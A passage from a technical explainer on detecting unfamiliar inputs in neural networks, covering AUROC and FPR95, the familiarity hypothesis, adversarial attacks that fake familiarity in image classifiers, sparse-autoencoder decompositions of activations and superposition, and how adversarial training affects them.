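One of the two standard measures is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the score is a distance, and three familiar inputs have distances of 1, 2 and 5 while two unfamiliar ones have distances of 3 and 6, the unfamiliar input has the larger distance in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Many papers multiply the value by 100.

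A detector in use needs a threshold, which the AUROC does not assess. To calculate the false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall (FPR95), researchers set the threshold so that the detector correctly identifies 95 per cent of one group, then measure its error rate on the other. Papers differ on which group the 95 per cent applies to. Hein and colleagues set their threshold to accept 95 per cent of the familiar photographs and measured the share of house numbers that were wrongly accepted. Other papers set it to flag 95 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs and measure the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake.

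### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer asked what such detectors respond to. The one they studied flags an image if its highest class score is low, without converting the scores to probabilities. According to their familiarity hypothesis, it works mainly because an unfamiliar object lacks the features of known classes, not because the network detects the object's new features.

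Some evidence comes from counting active neurons. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those six classes activated about ten neurons above a chosen level, while images of the other four activated only about six.

They also tested whether the missing activity concerned the object or its background. Using a network trained to recognise eight kinds of object, they blurred the object in each familiar photograph and recorded which neurons changed. They then measured how much each group of neurons contributed to the class scores of 857 photographs of seven new kinds of object. For the most suspicious of these photographs, the highest class score was about 7.5 below its usual value, and about 6.2 of that shortfall came from neurons that normally respond to the object and raise the score of its class. Across all the photographs, this group explained nearly all the variation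 in the highest score.

Two further experiments fit the hypothesis. If detection depends on familiarity, blurring a known object should make it harder to distinguish from a new one. Replacing clear known objects with blurred ones in the comparison lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing. Learning more features should improve detection. When the network trained on 80 additional CIFAR-100 classes alongside the ten known ones, the AUROC for detecting ten new classes rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

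These experiments treat each neuron as a feature, which is a rough approximation if the layer uses superposition. A neuron that responds to several features can be inactive because all of them are absent or because their contributions cancel.

The hypothesis implies that a false activation can hide an unfamiliar object, because detection relies on the absence of familiar features and a false activation supplies one. A familiar object next to the new one has the same effect because it keeps the highest class score high. Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that an attacker could easily hide a new object by adding familiar features to the image.

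### Attacks that add false familiarity

Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues tested that prediction in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Their network had learned 20 classes from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and they used 180 other classes as unfamiliar ones. On unaltered images, the highest class score separated familiar from unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of 0.83.

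A "false familiarity" attack changes an image slightly to raise its highest class score. When the attacker altered only the unfamiliar images, a single gradient step lowered the AUROC to 0.12, and repeated small steps under the same limit lowered it to 0.01. An AUROC near zero means that almost every unfamiliar image looked more familiar than almost every familiar one. The opposite attack, which makes familiar images look new, was somewhat less effective, lowering the AUROC to 0.34 with one step and 0.06 with repeated steps.

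Raising the highest class score had little effect on the AUROC, however, when the attacker did not know which images were unfamiliar and altered all of them. The familiar images' scores rose as well, so the order stayed much the same. But the single-step attack could still raise the median score of the unfamiliar images above the 99th percentile of the original scores, so a detector with a threshold fixed beforehand would accept most of them.

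Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried using the attack as a detector by measuring how much it changes an image's score. The change gave an AUROC of 0.81, slightly worse than the score itself, and was so closely correlated with the score that it seems to add little.

The experiment covers one dataset and one type of network. It confirms that an input can easily be made to seem familiar to a network, but doesn't show how the attack works inside the network. The altered pixels might activate many features that overlap with those of a known class, as Gorton and Lewis propose, or they might exploit patterns that do accompany the class.

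### Adding a sign of unfamiliar features

If detectors fail because they look only for missing familiar features, they should also look for activity that doesn't belong. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier already contains some of this information but discards it when it scores classes, a claim they call the attenuation hypothesis. To score a class, the classifier multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the products. A neuron that doesn't matter for that class has a weight near zero, so its activity adds little to the score even if it is highly unusual.

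Their method, COSTARR, compares both the activity and the products with their usual values. Let $F$ be the list of activities, $W_j$ the weights of the predicted class $j$, and $F \odot W_j$ the list of products. COSTARR joins the two lists into a longer one, $C_j$, and compares it with the average list $\mu_j$ of training images from that class:

$$S = \lambda \cdot \tfrac12\bigl(1+\cos(C_j,\mu_j)\bigr),$$

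where $\lambda$ is the highest class score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high $S$ means that the input looks familiar.

Suppose a class has weights (1, 0) and its typical activity is (1, 0). An unfamiliar object with activity (1, 1) has the same class score and the same products, so neither shows that the object is unfamiliar. But the joined list is (1, 0, 1, 0) for the typical activity and (1, 1, 1, 0) for the new object, so $\lambda$ is multiplied by 0.91 instead of 1.

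Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the effect with one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average class score was 8.96 for 40 images of that class and 8.14 for the unfamiliar images that the network most confidently assigned to it, so the two groups are hard to tell apart by this score. Their average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369, a larger relative difference. This example was chosen as an illustration, but the paper also reports statistically significant gains across five network designs, and both lists were necessary for those gains. The method also tends to reject familiar images that the network has misclassified, because it compares them with the average of the wrong class. That may be welcome if the aim is to avoid all errors.

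The length of the activation vector alone is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Under the familiarity hypothesis, unfamiliar objects should produce shorter vectors, and several studies have found that they do. But an earlier detector called PostMax divides the highest class score by the vector's length because unfamiliar objects had longer vectors in its tests. Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern in either direction.

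COSTARR can detect unusual activity only in neurons that respond to the new object. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) instead examines the input itself. It uses a type of network whose entire computation for one image can be written as a single linear map, and derives from that map an explanation showing which parts of the image the network used. A larger angle between the explanation and the image means that the explanation leaves more of the image unaccounted for. The paper adds this angle-based measure to a nearest-neighbour distance.

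Their tests instead measure how well a method can tell whether an image belongs to the one class treated as normal. The average AUROC over eight benchmarks was 94.6, compared with 93.9 for the best earlier method they compared. (The paper reports an average of 95.3, which doesn't match its eight values.) The gain was at most 0.4 points on the four benchmarks with the highest scores, where there was little room to improve, and 1.7 points where the unfamiliar images came from the classes most similar to the normal one.

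### Near and far cases in 2026

Researchers now usually report results separately for far and near unfamiliar inputs. Far inputs look quite unlike the training classes, such as close-ups of textures shown to a network trained on objects. Near inputs belong to new classes that resemble known ones. Bendale and Boult had already noted that their detector may fail to reject a new kind of shark because its pattern of class scores is too similar to that of a known shark. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network tends to confuse a new class with a known one more confidently the more closely they resemble each other.

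*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 18 detectors on networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table shows the AUROC, multiplied by 100, for the five types above on two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T) and one older convolutional network (ResNet-50). The last two rows show MDS++, a Mahalanobis variant that normalises the activation vectors, and MDS++ combined with PLUS, Shin and Kim's own method.

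| Detector | ViT-B/16 near | ViT-B/16 far | ResNet-50 near | ResNet-50 far | Swin-T near | Swin-T far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 73.5 | 86.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 76.8 | 86.3 |
| Energy | 62.4 | 79.0 | 75.9 | 89.5 | 73.2 | 81.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.0 | 92.7 | 55.4 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 91.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.9 | 90.7 | 68.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 89.2 |
| ViM | 77.0 | 92.9 | 72.0 | 92.6 | 75.3 | 93.3 |
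| MDS++ | 79.9 | 93.3 | 74.7 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| MDS++ with PLUS | 81.1 | 92.3 | 78.2 | 95.5 | 80.9 | 93.0 |

Every detector does worse on near cases, and the best of the five basic types depends on the network. For near cases, the Mahalanobis distance is the best of the five on ViT-B/16 but barely better than guessing on ResNet-50. Much of that failure seems to come from how the vectors are scaled, because normalising them raises the result from 55.4 to 74.7.

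Shin and Kim's comparison also qualifies one of the arguments for the familiarity hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that the highest class score would perform better than the Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight to features irrelevant to the predicted class. In their tests, it performed much better, scoring 0.88 against 0.60 on CIFAR-10. In Shin and Kim's comparison, it also performs better on ResNet-50 (76.5 against 55.4), but worse on ViT-B/16 (68.3 against 79.0).

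PLUS looks for small deviations within the class that the network has predicted. It first scales the activation vector to length one. For each class, it takes the 16 directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that are most active on training images of that class. Within the subspace that these directions span, it measures the vector's Mahalanobis distance from the class's average, using that class's own scatter. It then standardises this distance and adds half of it to another detector's score. For example, a picture wrongly classified as a wheel might be unremarkable among all training images but have an odd mixture of the features that wheels usually have.

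Adding PLUS improved the near-case AUROC for all 18 detectors on all seven networks that Shin and Kim tested. Far cases sometimes became slightly harder to detect, by at most 1.8 points on any dataset. Random 16-dimensional subspaces produced no near-case gain, so the choice of directions matters. But the gain doesn't necessarily depend on the sparse autoencoder having found real features. Directions from principal component analysis, which finds where a class's vectors vary most, worked slightly better on the two transformers in the table and worse on ResNet-50. Shin and Kim treat the dictionary as a geometric tool and don't claim that its entries have meaning.

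The best combinations in their comparison reach only about 81.5 for near cases on each of the three networks, and their lowest FPR95 is between 61 and 63 per cent. Shin and Kim call familiar images the negatives, so FPR95 is presumably the share of familiar images that the detector flags when it catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images belong to new but similar classes. At an FPR95 of 63 per cent, the detector flags 95 of them along with about 6,200 familiar images, so only 1.5 per cent of the flagged images are unfamiliar. For far cases, MDS++ on ViT-B/16 has an FPR95 of 25 per cent. With the same proportion of unfamiliar images, fewer than 4 per cent of the images it flags would be unfamiliar. A stricter threshold would flag fewer familiar images but miss more of the unfamiliar ones.

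### An alarm does not identify overlap

If a detector flags the cat at the window, that isn't a sign of interference, even though the pentagon layer does detect a wheel that isn't there. We can see this by looking at the same picture in a layer without overlap.

A layer that gives each of the five features its own neuron, as in the earlier comparison, correctly detects no wheel. If familiar inputs again contain one feature each, with a scatter of 0.1, the input's vector, (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), is still ten standard deviations from the nearest class average, compared with 3.8 in the pentagon layer. The highest softmax probability is 50 per cent instead of 97, so a detector that uses it is also more likely to flag the input. Both detectors give a stronger signal in the layer without the false activation because they respond to the unusual combination of features, not to the overlap between them.

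The energy is misleading in a different way. In the layer without overlap, the combination's energy is −10.7, slightly lower than a single feature's, so the combination looks a little more familiar than usual.

Interference can occur without triggering an alarm. At strength 1.62, the blend in the pentagon layer produces the same activation as a wheel, so every detector classifies the input as normal when the false activation is most convincing. An object for which the network has no feature can trigger an alarm in either layer.

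Running the same inputs through networks with different amounts of overlap could show whether alarms and interference tend to occur together. For a single error, though, we would need to know which features contributed to the activation vector and how much each added to the false readout.

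## Can splitting an activation into features reveal a blend?

Scores computed from a whole activation vector don't show which features contributed to the vector. To find out, researchers learn a dictionary of directions from many activation vectors and write a new vector as a sum of a few of those directions. If the network's output for the photograph of the cat at the window includes "wheel", but the sum consists of "fur" and "window", the "wheel" output is probably due to a false activation.

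The sum can also look suspicious without settling whether the activation is a blend. It may combine latents that hardly ever occurred together in training, or leave a large part of the activation unexplained. Some latents may be weaker than usual, or conflict with each other, as "indoors" and "open sea" do.

### Learning the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the activation vector $h$ into a list of latent activities $\hat a$, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a vector:

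$$\hat a = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i \hat a_i\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. Training adjusts these directions, the matrix $U$ and the biases $b$ and $c$ to reduce the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \hat a_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

The first term is the squared length of the remainder, the part of $h$ that the sum leaves out. The second term penalises total activity, which keeps most latents at zero. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could reduce the penalty just by making the activities small and the directions long. A top-k autoencoder has no such penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest activities for each input.

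In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and their sum explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

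Up to 35 per cent of the variance is unexplained on ordinary text, so a remainder is suspicious only if it is unusually large, and even then the content may be familiar. Shi and colleagues describe measurements on Gemma 2 models in which a linear formula predicted the remainder's squared length from the activation vector, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. Some ordinary text therefore consistently leaves a large remainder, so an input's remainder should be compared with those of similar familiar inputs.

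### Encoding in one step or searching

The encoder calculates each latent's activity in one step, using a projection, a bias and a ReLU. A network's own readouts use the same operations, so the encoder can make the same mistakes as the network it is meant to check. A sparse solver instead searches for the best set of strengths:

$$\min_{a\,\ge\,0}\ \tfrac12\Bigl\lVert h - \sum_i a_i d_i\Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i .$$

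The solver adjusts all the strengths together, so once one latent accounts for part of the vector, that part no longer counts as evidence for the others.

This table compares the two methods on the pentagon. The encoder uses the five feature directions and a bias of −0.309. The solver searches for the feature strengths with the smallest total that reproduce the vector exactly.

| Input | One-step encoder | Sparse solver |
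|---|---|---|
| Wheel at strength 1 | wheel 0.69 | wheel 1 |
| Wheel at strength 2 | wheel 1.69, fur 0.31, window 0.31 | wheel 2 |
| Wheel and fur at strength 1 | wheel 1, fur 1 | wheel 1, fur 1 |
| Fur and window at strength 1 | wheel 0.31 | wheel 0.62 |

When the wheel feature has strength 2, it produces more interference than the bias removes, so the encoder also gives small activations to fur and window. The solver assigns the whole vector to the wheel. Training can find better weights and biases than these, but they are still fixed in advance for all inputs.

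One-step encoders are much faster than solvers. Shi and colleagues also summarise a theoretical argument for them. Like a one-step encoder, a network's next layer cannot run a search, so it may not use features that only a search can find. The researchers who made this argument have not tested it.

Comparing the readout with the solver's answer helps detect a blend. Suppose that in a layer with at least three dimensions, the directions for fur and window are at right angles, and each overlaps with the direction for wheel by 0.3. A picture with fur and a window, each at strength 1, then has a wheel readout of 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If the dictionary contains only these three directions, the solver finds fur at 1, window at 1 and no wheel. These strengths also explain the false readout, since fur and window contribute 0.3 each.

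A solver could work in wide layers too. Shi and colleagues compare how wide a layer must be to recover every combination of $k$ active features out of $n$. A single linear map needs a width that grows roughly with $k^2$, while a solver needs a width roughly proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ if the directions are suitably arranged. With twenty of 5,000 features active, $k\log(n/k)$ is about 110. A layer of 512 dimensions may therefore contain enough information to recover all twenty, even though the random estimate gives nearly thirty false activations when features are read with a threshold. However, the solver needs accurate directions, which researchers have to estimate.

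### When one vector has two explanations

In the last row of the table, both methods fail because a wheel alone at strength 0.618 produces the same vector as fur and window at strength 1 each. The solver returns the wheel because one feature with a strength of 0.618 is a sparser explanation than two with a total strength of 2. Mixtures of the two explanations also fit, such as wheel at 0.31 with fur and window at 0.5 each. All of them reproduce the vector exactly, so the remainder is zero and doesn't reveal the error.

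The only sign of a blend is that 0.618 is weak for a wheel. This helps only if wheels in the training images nearly always had a strength of about 1. The sign disappears when fur and window both have a strength of 1.62, because together they match a wheel of normal strength.

There is a general condition for avoiding this ambiguity. Suppose that two different lists of strengths, $a$ and $a'$, each have at most $k$ active features and produce the same vector. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

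$$\sum_i (a_i - a'_i)\,d_i = 0 .$$

At most $2k$ of the differences $a_i - a'_i$ are nonzero, and their directions must be linearly dependent, meaning one is a weighted sum of the others. So if every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, no two such lists can produce the same vector, and the explanation with at most $k$ active features is unique. Conversely, if some set of $2k$ directions is dependent, moving half the terms of the dependence equation to the other side gives two different lists that produce the same vector.

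Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so $2k$ can be at most 2. A plane therefore guarantees a unique explanation only when a single feature is active. The pentagon meets the condition for $k=1$, because no two of its directions lie on the same line, but fails it for $k=2$. The cat at the window is an example of this failure, because fur plus window equals 0.618 times wheel.

The condition allows negative strengths. If strengths can't be negative, a layer can sometimes do better than the condition implies. For instance, two opposite directions on a line are dependent, but a ReLU can still separate the two features when only one is present. Similarly, the solver correctly identified wheel and fur in the table, although two features were active.

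In a layer with $m$ dimensions, the condition can hold for up to $m/2$ active features, or 256 features for 512 dimensions, and random directions reach this limit. But searching for a unique explanation may take impractically long, and a small error in the vector can make a wrong explanation fit just as well.

Width also doesn't help if a layer arranges its features in separate blocks, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did. Five features that form a pentagon in their own plane remain ambiguous even if the layer has hundreds of other dimensions.

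### Detectors that use sparse codes

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turned the decomposition into a detector called SAID, published in July 2026. They trained a top-k autoencoder on each of several layers of an image classifier, using only familiar images. For each class $y$ and layer $l$, they stored the average list of latent activities, $\mu_{y,l}$. The score of a new image is the cosine similarity between its own list and the average list of the class that the network predicts, averaged over the layers in the set $L$:

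$$S = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L} \frac{\hat a_l\cdot \mu_{y,l}}{\lVert \hat a_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{y,l}\rVert} .$$

The detector flags images with a low score. If a class has the average list (1, 1, 0), an image with (1, 0, 1) scores 0.5. An image with (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores 1, because cosine similarity ignores overall strength. For the blend in the pentagon, the decomposition contains only a weak wheel, so the score would be 1 and SAID would miss the blend.

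The networks had learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each row of the table compares SAID's AUROC, multiplied by 100, with the highest AUROC among seven other detectors. The hardest set, SSB-Hard, contains new classes that resemble the known ones.

| Network | Unfamiliar images | SAID | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | All eight sets | 92.4 | 89.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Five sets of ordinary photographs | 88.9 | 87.5 |
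| ViT-B/16 | SSB-Hard | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| ResNet-50 | All eight sets | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Five sets of ordinary photographs | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SSB-Hard | 64.3 | 72.5 |

The other three sets contain handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and medical images related to COVID-19, all of which look nothing like the training photographs. Leaving out these sets halves SAID's lead on the vision transformer and removes it on ResNet-50. On SSB-Hard with ResNet-50, SAID is eight points behind a detector that uses only the highest class score.

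Some of SAID's advantage may also come from using several layers. Adding earlier layers improved its AUROC on every dataset. But the same change also improved a nearest-neighbour detector, with or without sparse codes, and by a larger relative amount.

The codes are not very sparse either. On the vision transformer, the dictionaries had 2,048 latents, with 128 active in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones. This network's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, so even the best possible dictionary could guarantee a unique explanation only up to 384 active latents.

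Karmacharya and colleagues also checked whether the active latents matched what was in the images. A vision-language model labelled each latent based on the 25 training images that activated it most. It then judged whether the labels of each image's most active latents fitted that image, using 200 familiar images and 200 of each of two unfamiliar kinds. The labels fitted the familiar images better, especially in later layers.

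A top-k autoencoder activates the same number of latents on every image, even if few of them fit. When a latent is active but its concept is not in the image, the apparent false activation may therefore come from the autoencoder and not from the classifier. Karmacharya and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed number may be too restrictive.

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) examined how activity is distributed among a class's latents. They trained a top-k autoencoder with 7,680 latents, 128 of them active at a time, on the vector that ViT-B/16 uses to summarise a whole image. Each ImageNet class had its own set of typically strong latents, and these sets hardly overlapped.

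Unfamiliar images activated the typical latents of whichever class the network assigned them to. For example, images from the wildlife collection iNaturalist that the network classified as "plant pot" activated the latents for plant pots but hardly any of those for rosehips. But the unfamiliar images activated the typical latents more weakly than real members of the class did, and the activity was spread more evenly.

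The detector measures this evenness. It takes the latents that are usually strongest in the predicted class and divides their activities by the total, which gives shares $P_i$ for the image and $Q_i$ for the class average. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i} .$$

If the class average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a familiar image with shares (0.65, 0.2, 0.15) scores 0.01, while an unfamiliar one with (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) scores 0.23. Because the shares add up to 1, the score also does not measure overall strength, even though weaker activation was one of the two differences Oh and colleagues found.

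On ViT-B/16, the detector accepted 41.0 per cent of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar ones. The best of the twelve other detectors, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 43.4 per cent but had a slightly higher AUROC (87.6 against 87.3). On the transformer Swin-T, the Mahalanobis variant was better by both measures.

Neither result alone shows that superposition caused the network's errors, since an unusual set of features also looks unusual in a layer without overlap. Resemblance could explain the plant pots, because photographs of plants contain leaves, as do many of plant pots. Oh and colleagues did not investigate what individual latents represent, so they can't say whether the active ones matched something in the image.

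### How a dictionary can mislead

Training rewards a dictionary for reproducing activations as sparse sums, which doesn't always produce one latent per feature. Suppose that fur and window have directions at right angles and often occur together at strength 1. With separate latents, the total activity is 2. One latent that points halfway between them reproduces the same vector with an activity of 1.41, so the penalty is smaller and only one latent is active. If the dictionary contains such a latent, a new blend of fur and window looks like a single familiar feature.

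Two related failures distort the comparison with the training data:

- **Feature splitting** divides a general feature among narrower latents, such as "cat fur" and "dog fur". Each narrow latent occurs with "window" less often than fur does, so an ordinary combination can look rare.
- **Feature absorption** leaves gaps in a general latent because a more specific one takes over. A latent for words that start with S might be silent on "snake" because the latent for "snake" already includes that information. The general feature then seems to be missing from an input that has it.

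Absorption depends partly on how the dictionary is trained. Shi and colleagues report an experiment on Gemma 2 2B that measured absorption for latents representing a word's first letter. Training smaller parts of the dictionary to reproduce the activations on their own, as well as the whole dictionary, reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, but the dictionary explained two percentage points less of the variance.

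A dictionary can also miss features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about twenty active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, although their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth, a top-k autoencoder, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9 per cent.

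The test had unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. By the random estimate, twenty active features in 100 dimensions produce interference with a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.26 for 160 active latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The recovery rates may therefore be higher in real models. But all four designs mainly found the most common features, which is a problem because unfamiliar inputs may well contain rare ones.

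Both image detectors fit their dictionaries only to familiar data, which adds to this problem. A classifier might have a feature for metal tubes that is almost never active on its training images. The dictionary would then lack a latent for that feature, and the activation from a microscope's tube would end up in the remainder or among latents for other things. Like the network, the encoder has also learned to suppress interference only for combinations of features in its training data.

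There is some evidence that the choice of training data matters. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries for a small language model did much better on causal tests of one task when trained on text from that task than when trained on general text. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the experimenters tuned the task-specific dictionaries more thoroughly.

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can also differ. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which the learned latents depended on the random starting weights. One run might learn separate latents for "fur" and "window" where another learns a single latent for both. A result that appears in only one of several dictionaries is weak evidence about the network.

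The most serious doubt is about the tests meant to show that latents are real features. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, and compared them with ordinary dictionaries, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model described latents and then predicted from the descriptions when they would be active. The near-random dictionaries scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90.

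Another test edited the model's activations by replacing some latent activities for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The goal was for the model to place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The near-random dictionaries scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited latents are features of the network.

Training could still add a good deal of information to the near-random directions, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that point. Dictionaries with fixed random directions did worse in the editing test, scoring between 0.57 and 0.62. These experiments used only language models, and nobody appears to have run the same controls on the image detectors.

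### Testing one suspicious prediction

Suppose a network detects a wheel in a photograph that doesn't seem to contain one. The following procedure uses the decomposition to look for the cause.

The first step is to decompose the activation vector into latents, preferably with a sparse solver, because interference can also mislead the encoder. The suspected contributors are the latents with the largest $\hat a_i\,(v\cdot d_i)$, where $v$ is the direction for "wheel". In the last layer, $v$ is known if "wheel" is one of the classes. In earlier layers, $v$ has to come from a latent, so the test depends even more on the dictionary.

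If the solver assigns a normal strength to "wheel" itself, interference is a less likely explanation, although the pentagon shows it is still possible. If most of the wheel readout comes from the remainder, the image may contain something the dictionary has no latent for.

The second step is to check how often the features occur together in the training data. Suppose that in a million training images, "fur" is active in 20,000 and "window" in 30,000. If the two were independent, they would both be active in about 600 images. If they are both active in only four, the network had little chance to learn to handle the combination.

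It also matters how often the contributors occur with wheels. If "wheel" is active in 10,000 of the images, we would expect it by chance in about 200 of the images with fur. A count near 200 means fur is no evidence for a wheel, so an overlap between the two features is probably accidental. A count of 5,000 would suggest the network learned a real association, even if it is misleading in this photograph.

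But an ordinary image will contain rare pairs too. Twenty active latents form 190 pairs, about two of which will be among the rarest 1 per cent. Some latents also hardly affect the network's output, so a rare combination of them would not explain a prediction. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary in which 593 latents clustered around a single direction, but altering that direction barely changed the model's output beyond the first token.

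**3. Remove the contributors.** This means subtracting their share of the vector and running the remaining layers on the result:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i\in C} (\hat a_i - \bar a_i)\,d_i .$$

$C$ is the set of suspected contributors and $\bar a_i$ is the average activity of latent $i$ on familiar inputs. Setting the latents to their averages instead of zero makes the edit less likely to create an unusual vector. The edit keeps the remainder, so losing it can't explain a change in the prediction.

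In the three-dimensional example, removing fur lowers the wheel readout from 0.6 to about 0.3, and removing both contributors lowers it to about zero. But the prediction could also disappear because the network uses fur and windows as evidence for wheels, as a classifier might use snow to recognise huskies. A second edit can separate these cases by removing only the overlap, as in the test proposed for unknown names:

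$$h'' = h - \Bigl(\sum_{i\in C} \hat a_i\,(v\cdot d_i)\Bigr)\,v .$$

This lowers the wheel readout to zero but leaves fur and window with readouts of 0.82. If later layers use those two as evidence for a wheel, the prediction should stay the same.

**4. The edits need controls.** The contributors are defined as latents that raise the wheel readout, so removing them lowers it even when there is a real wheel. With twenty active latents in 512 dimensions, about ten overlap positively with "wheel", and removing all ten lowers its readout by about 0.35. A real wheel at strength 1 should still be detected after this drop, and repeating the edits on photographs of real wheels would test this. A second control would remove other active latents whose combined vector is equally long.

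| Remove the contributors | Remove only their overlap | Remove other latents | What the outcome supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel disappears | Wheel disappears | Wheel remains | Interference in this layer caused the prediction |
| Wheel disappears | Wheel remains | Wheel remains | The network uses the contributors as evidence, through a shortcut or a learned combination |
| Wheel disappears | Wheel disappears | Wheel disappears | The prediction is easy to disturb, and its cause remains unknown |
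| Wheel remains | Wheel remains | Wheel remains | The cause is something else, such as a real resemblance, the remainder or another layer |

The first outcome is convincing only if it recurs with dictionaries from other training runs. It should also be clearer than it is with near-random dictionaries, given how well those performed in the editing test. The counts from the second step matter because removing the overlap would also hide the wheel if the network had learned the overlap as a useful association.

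The last outcome doesn't rule out interference, because the dictionary may have missed a contributor. Shi and colleagues report a toy experiment in which 22 latents had almost exactly the right directions, but some never activated when their feature was present. This happened to two of the latents in a well-trained dictionary and up to 17 in a poor one.

The procedure fails at the first step for the pentagon because the decomposition contains only a wheel and does not identify the contributors to remove. Covering the cat or the window in the photograph still works, because it changes the input before the two features merge into one vector.

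## Can the errors be reduced by changing the network?

Editing one activation vector can correct a false wheel detection in one photograph, but the network will make the same mistake on the next photograph of a cat at a window. A lasting fix has to change the feature directions, the number of features or the width of the layer. Researchers have tried all three, mostly to protect networks against attacks or to raise their ordinary accuracy, so we can often only infer how these changes affect errors on unfamiliar inputs.

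### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, with their correct answers. Rare combinations of features then count towards the loss, because an attacker looks for the combinations that interfere most. Gorton and Lewis trained their toy networks this way, giving clean and attacked inputs equal weight. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. Without this training, the average interference between features was about twice as high. The adversarially trained networks often withstood attacks even better than their number of features per dimension would suggest, which fits the conjecture that some patterns of interference are easier to exploit than others.

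Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the experiment and counted the features each network had dropped, meaning those whose directions had shrunk to a length below 0.01. Adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training at every sparsity tested. A second dataset had 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. At two of those levels, ordinary training kept all 100.

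The result is this clear partly because of the numbers chosen. In the sparsest data, the attacker could change an input by a length of about 0.9, while an active weak feature had a strength of about 0.19. An attack could therefore create or erase any weak feature, so a network that ignored them all did little worse. Real features may not divide so clearly into weak and strong.

Adversarial training also covers only small changes to familiar inputs. If an attacker can change an input by at most a tenth of its length, they can add a window to a picture of fur at strength 0.1, but not at strength 1. The picture of the cat at the window therefore remains outside the training data, and the network may still detect a wheel in it.

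### Easier to reconstruct

To study a real image classifier, whose features are unknown, Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They took versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes, and fitted top-k autoencoders with 8, 16 or 32 active latents to their activations. At each setting, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction errors. (The paper gives the layers widths of 256 to 2,048, which are those of the larger ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64 to 512.)

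They expect more superposition to raise the error for two reasons. The network has more features in total, and probably more of them active on each image, so a fixed number of latents leaves more features out. Dense overlap between features can also make the autoencoder activate the wrong latents.

But the error can fall without any change in overlap. Suppose a layer gives each feature its own neuron, and an autoencoder has one latent per feature but keeps only eight active. The autoencoder leaves out a fifth of the vector's squared length when ten equally strong features are active, and nothing when only five are. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error, but sparser activity would lower it. They standardised the activations, so a change of scale is an unlikely explanation.

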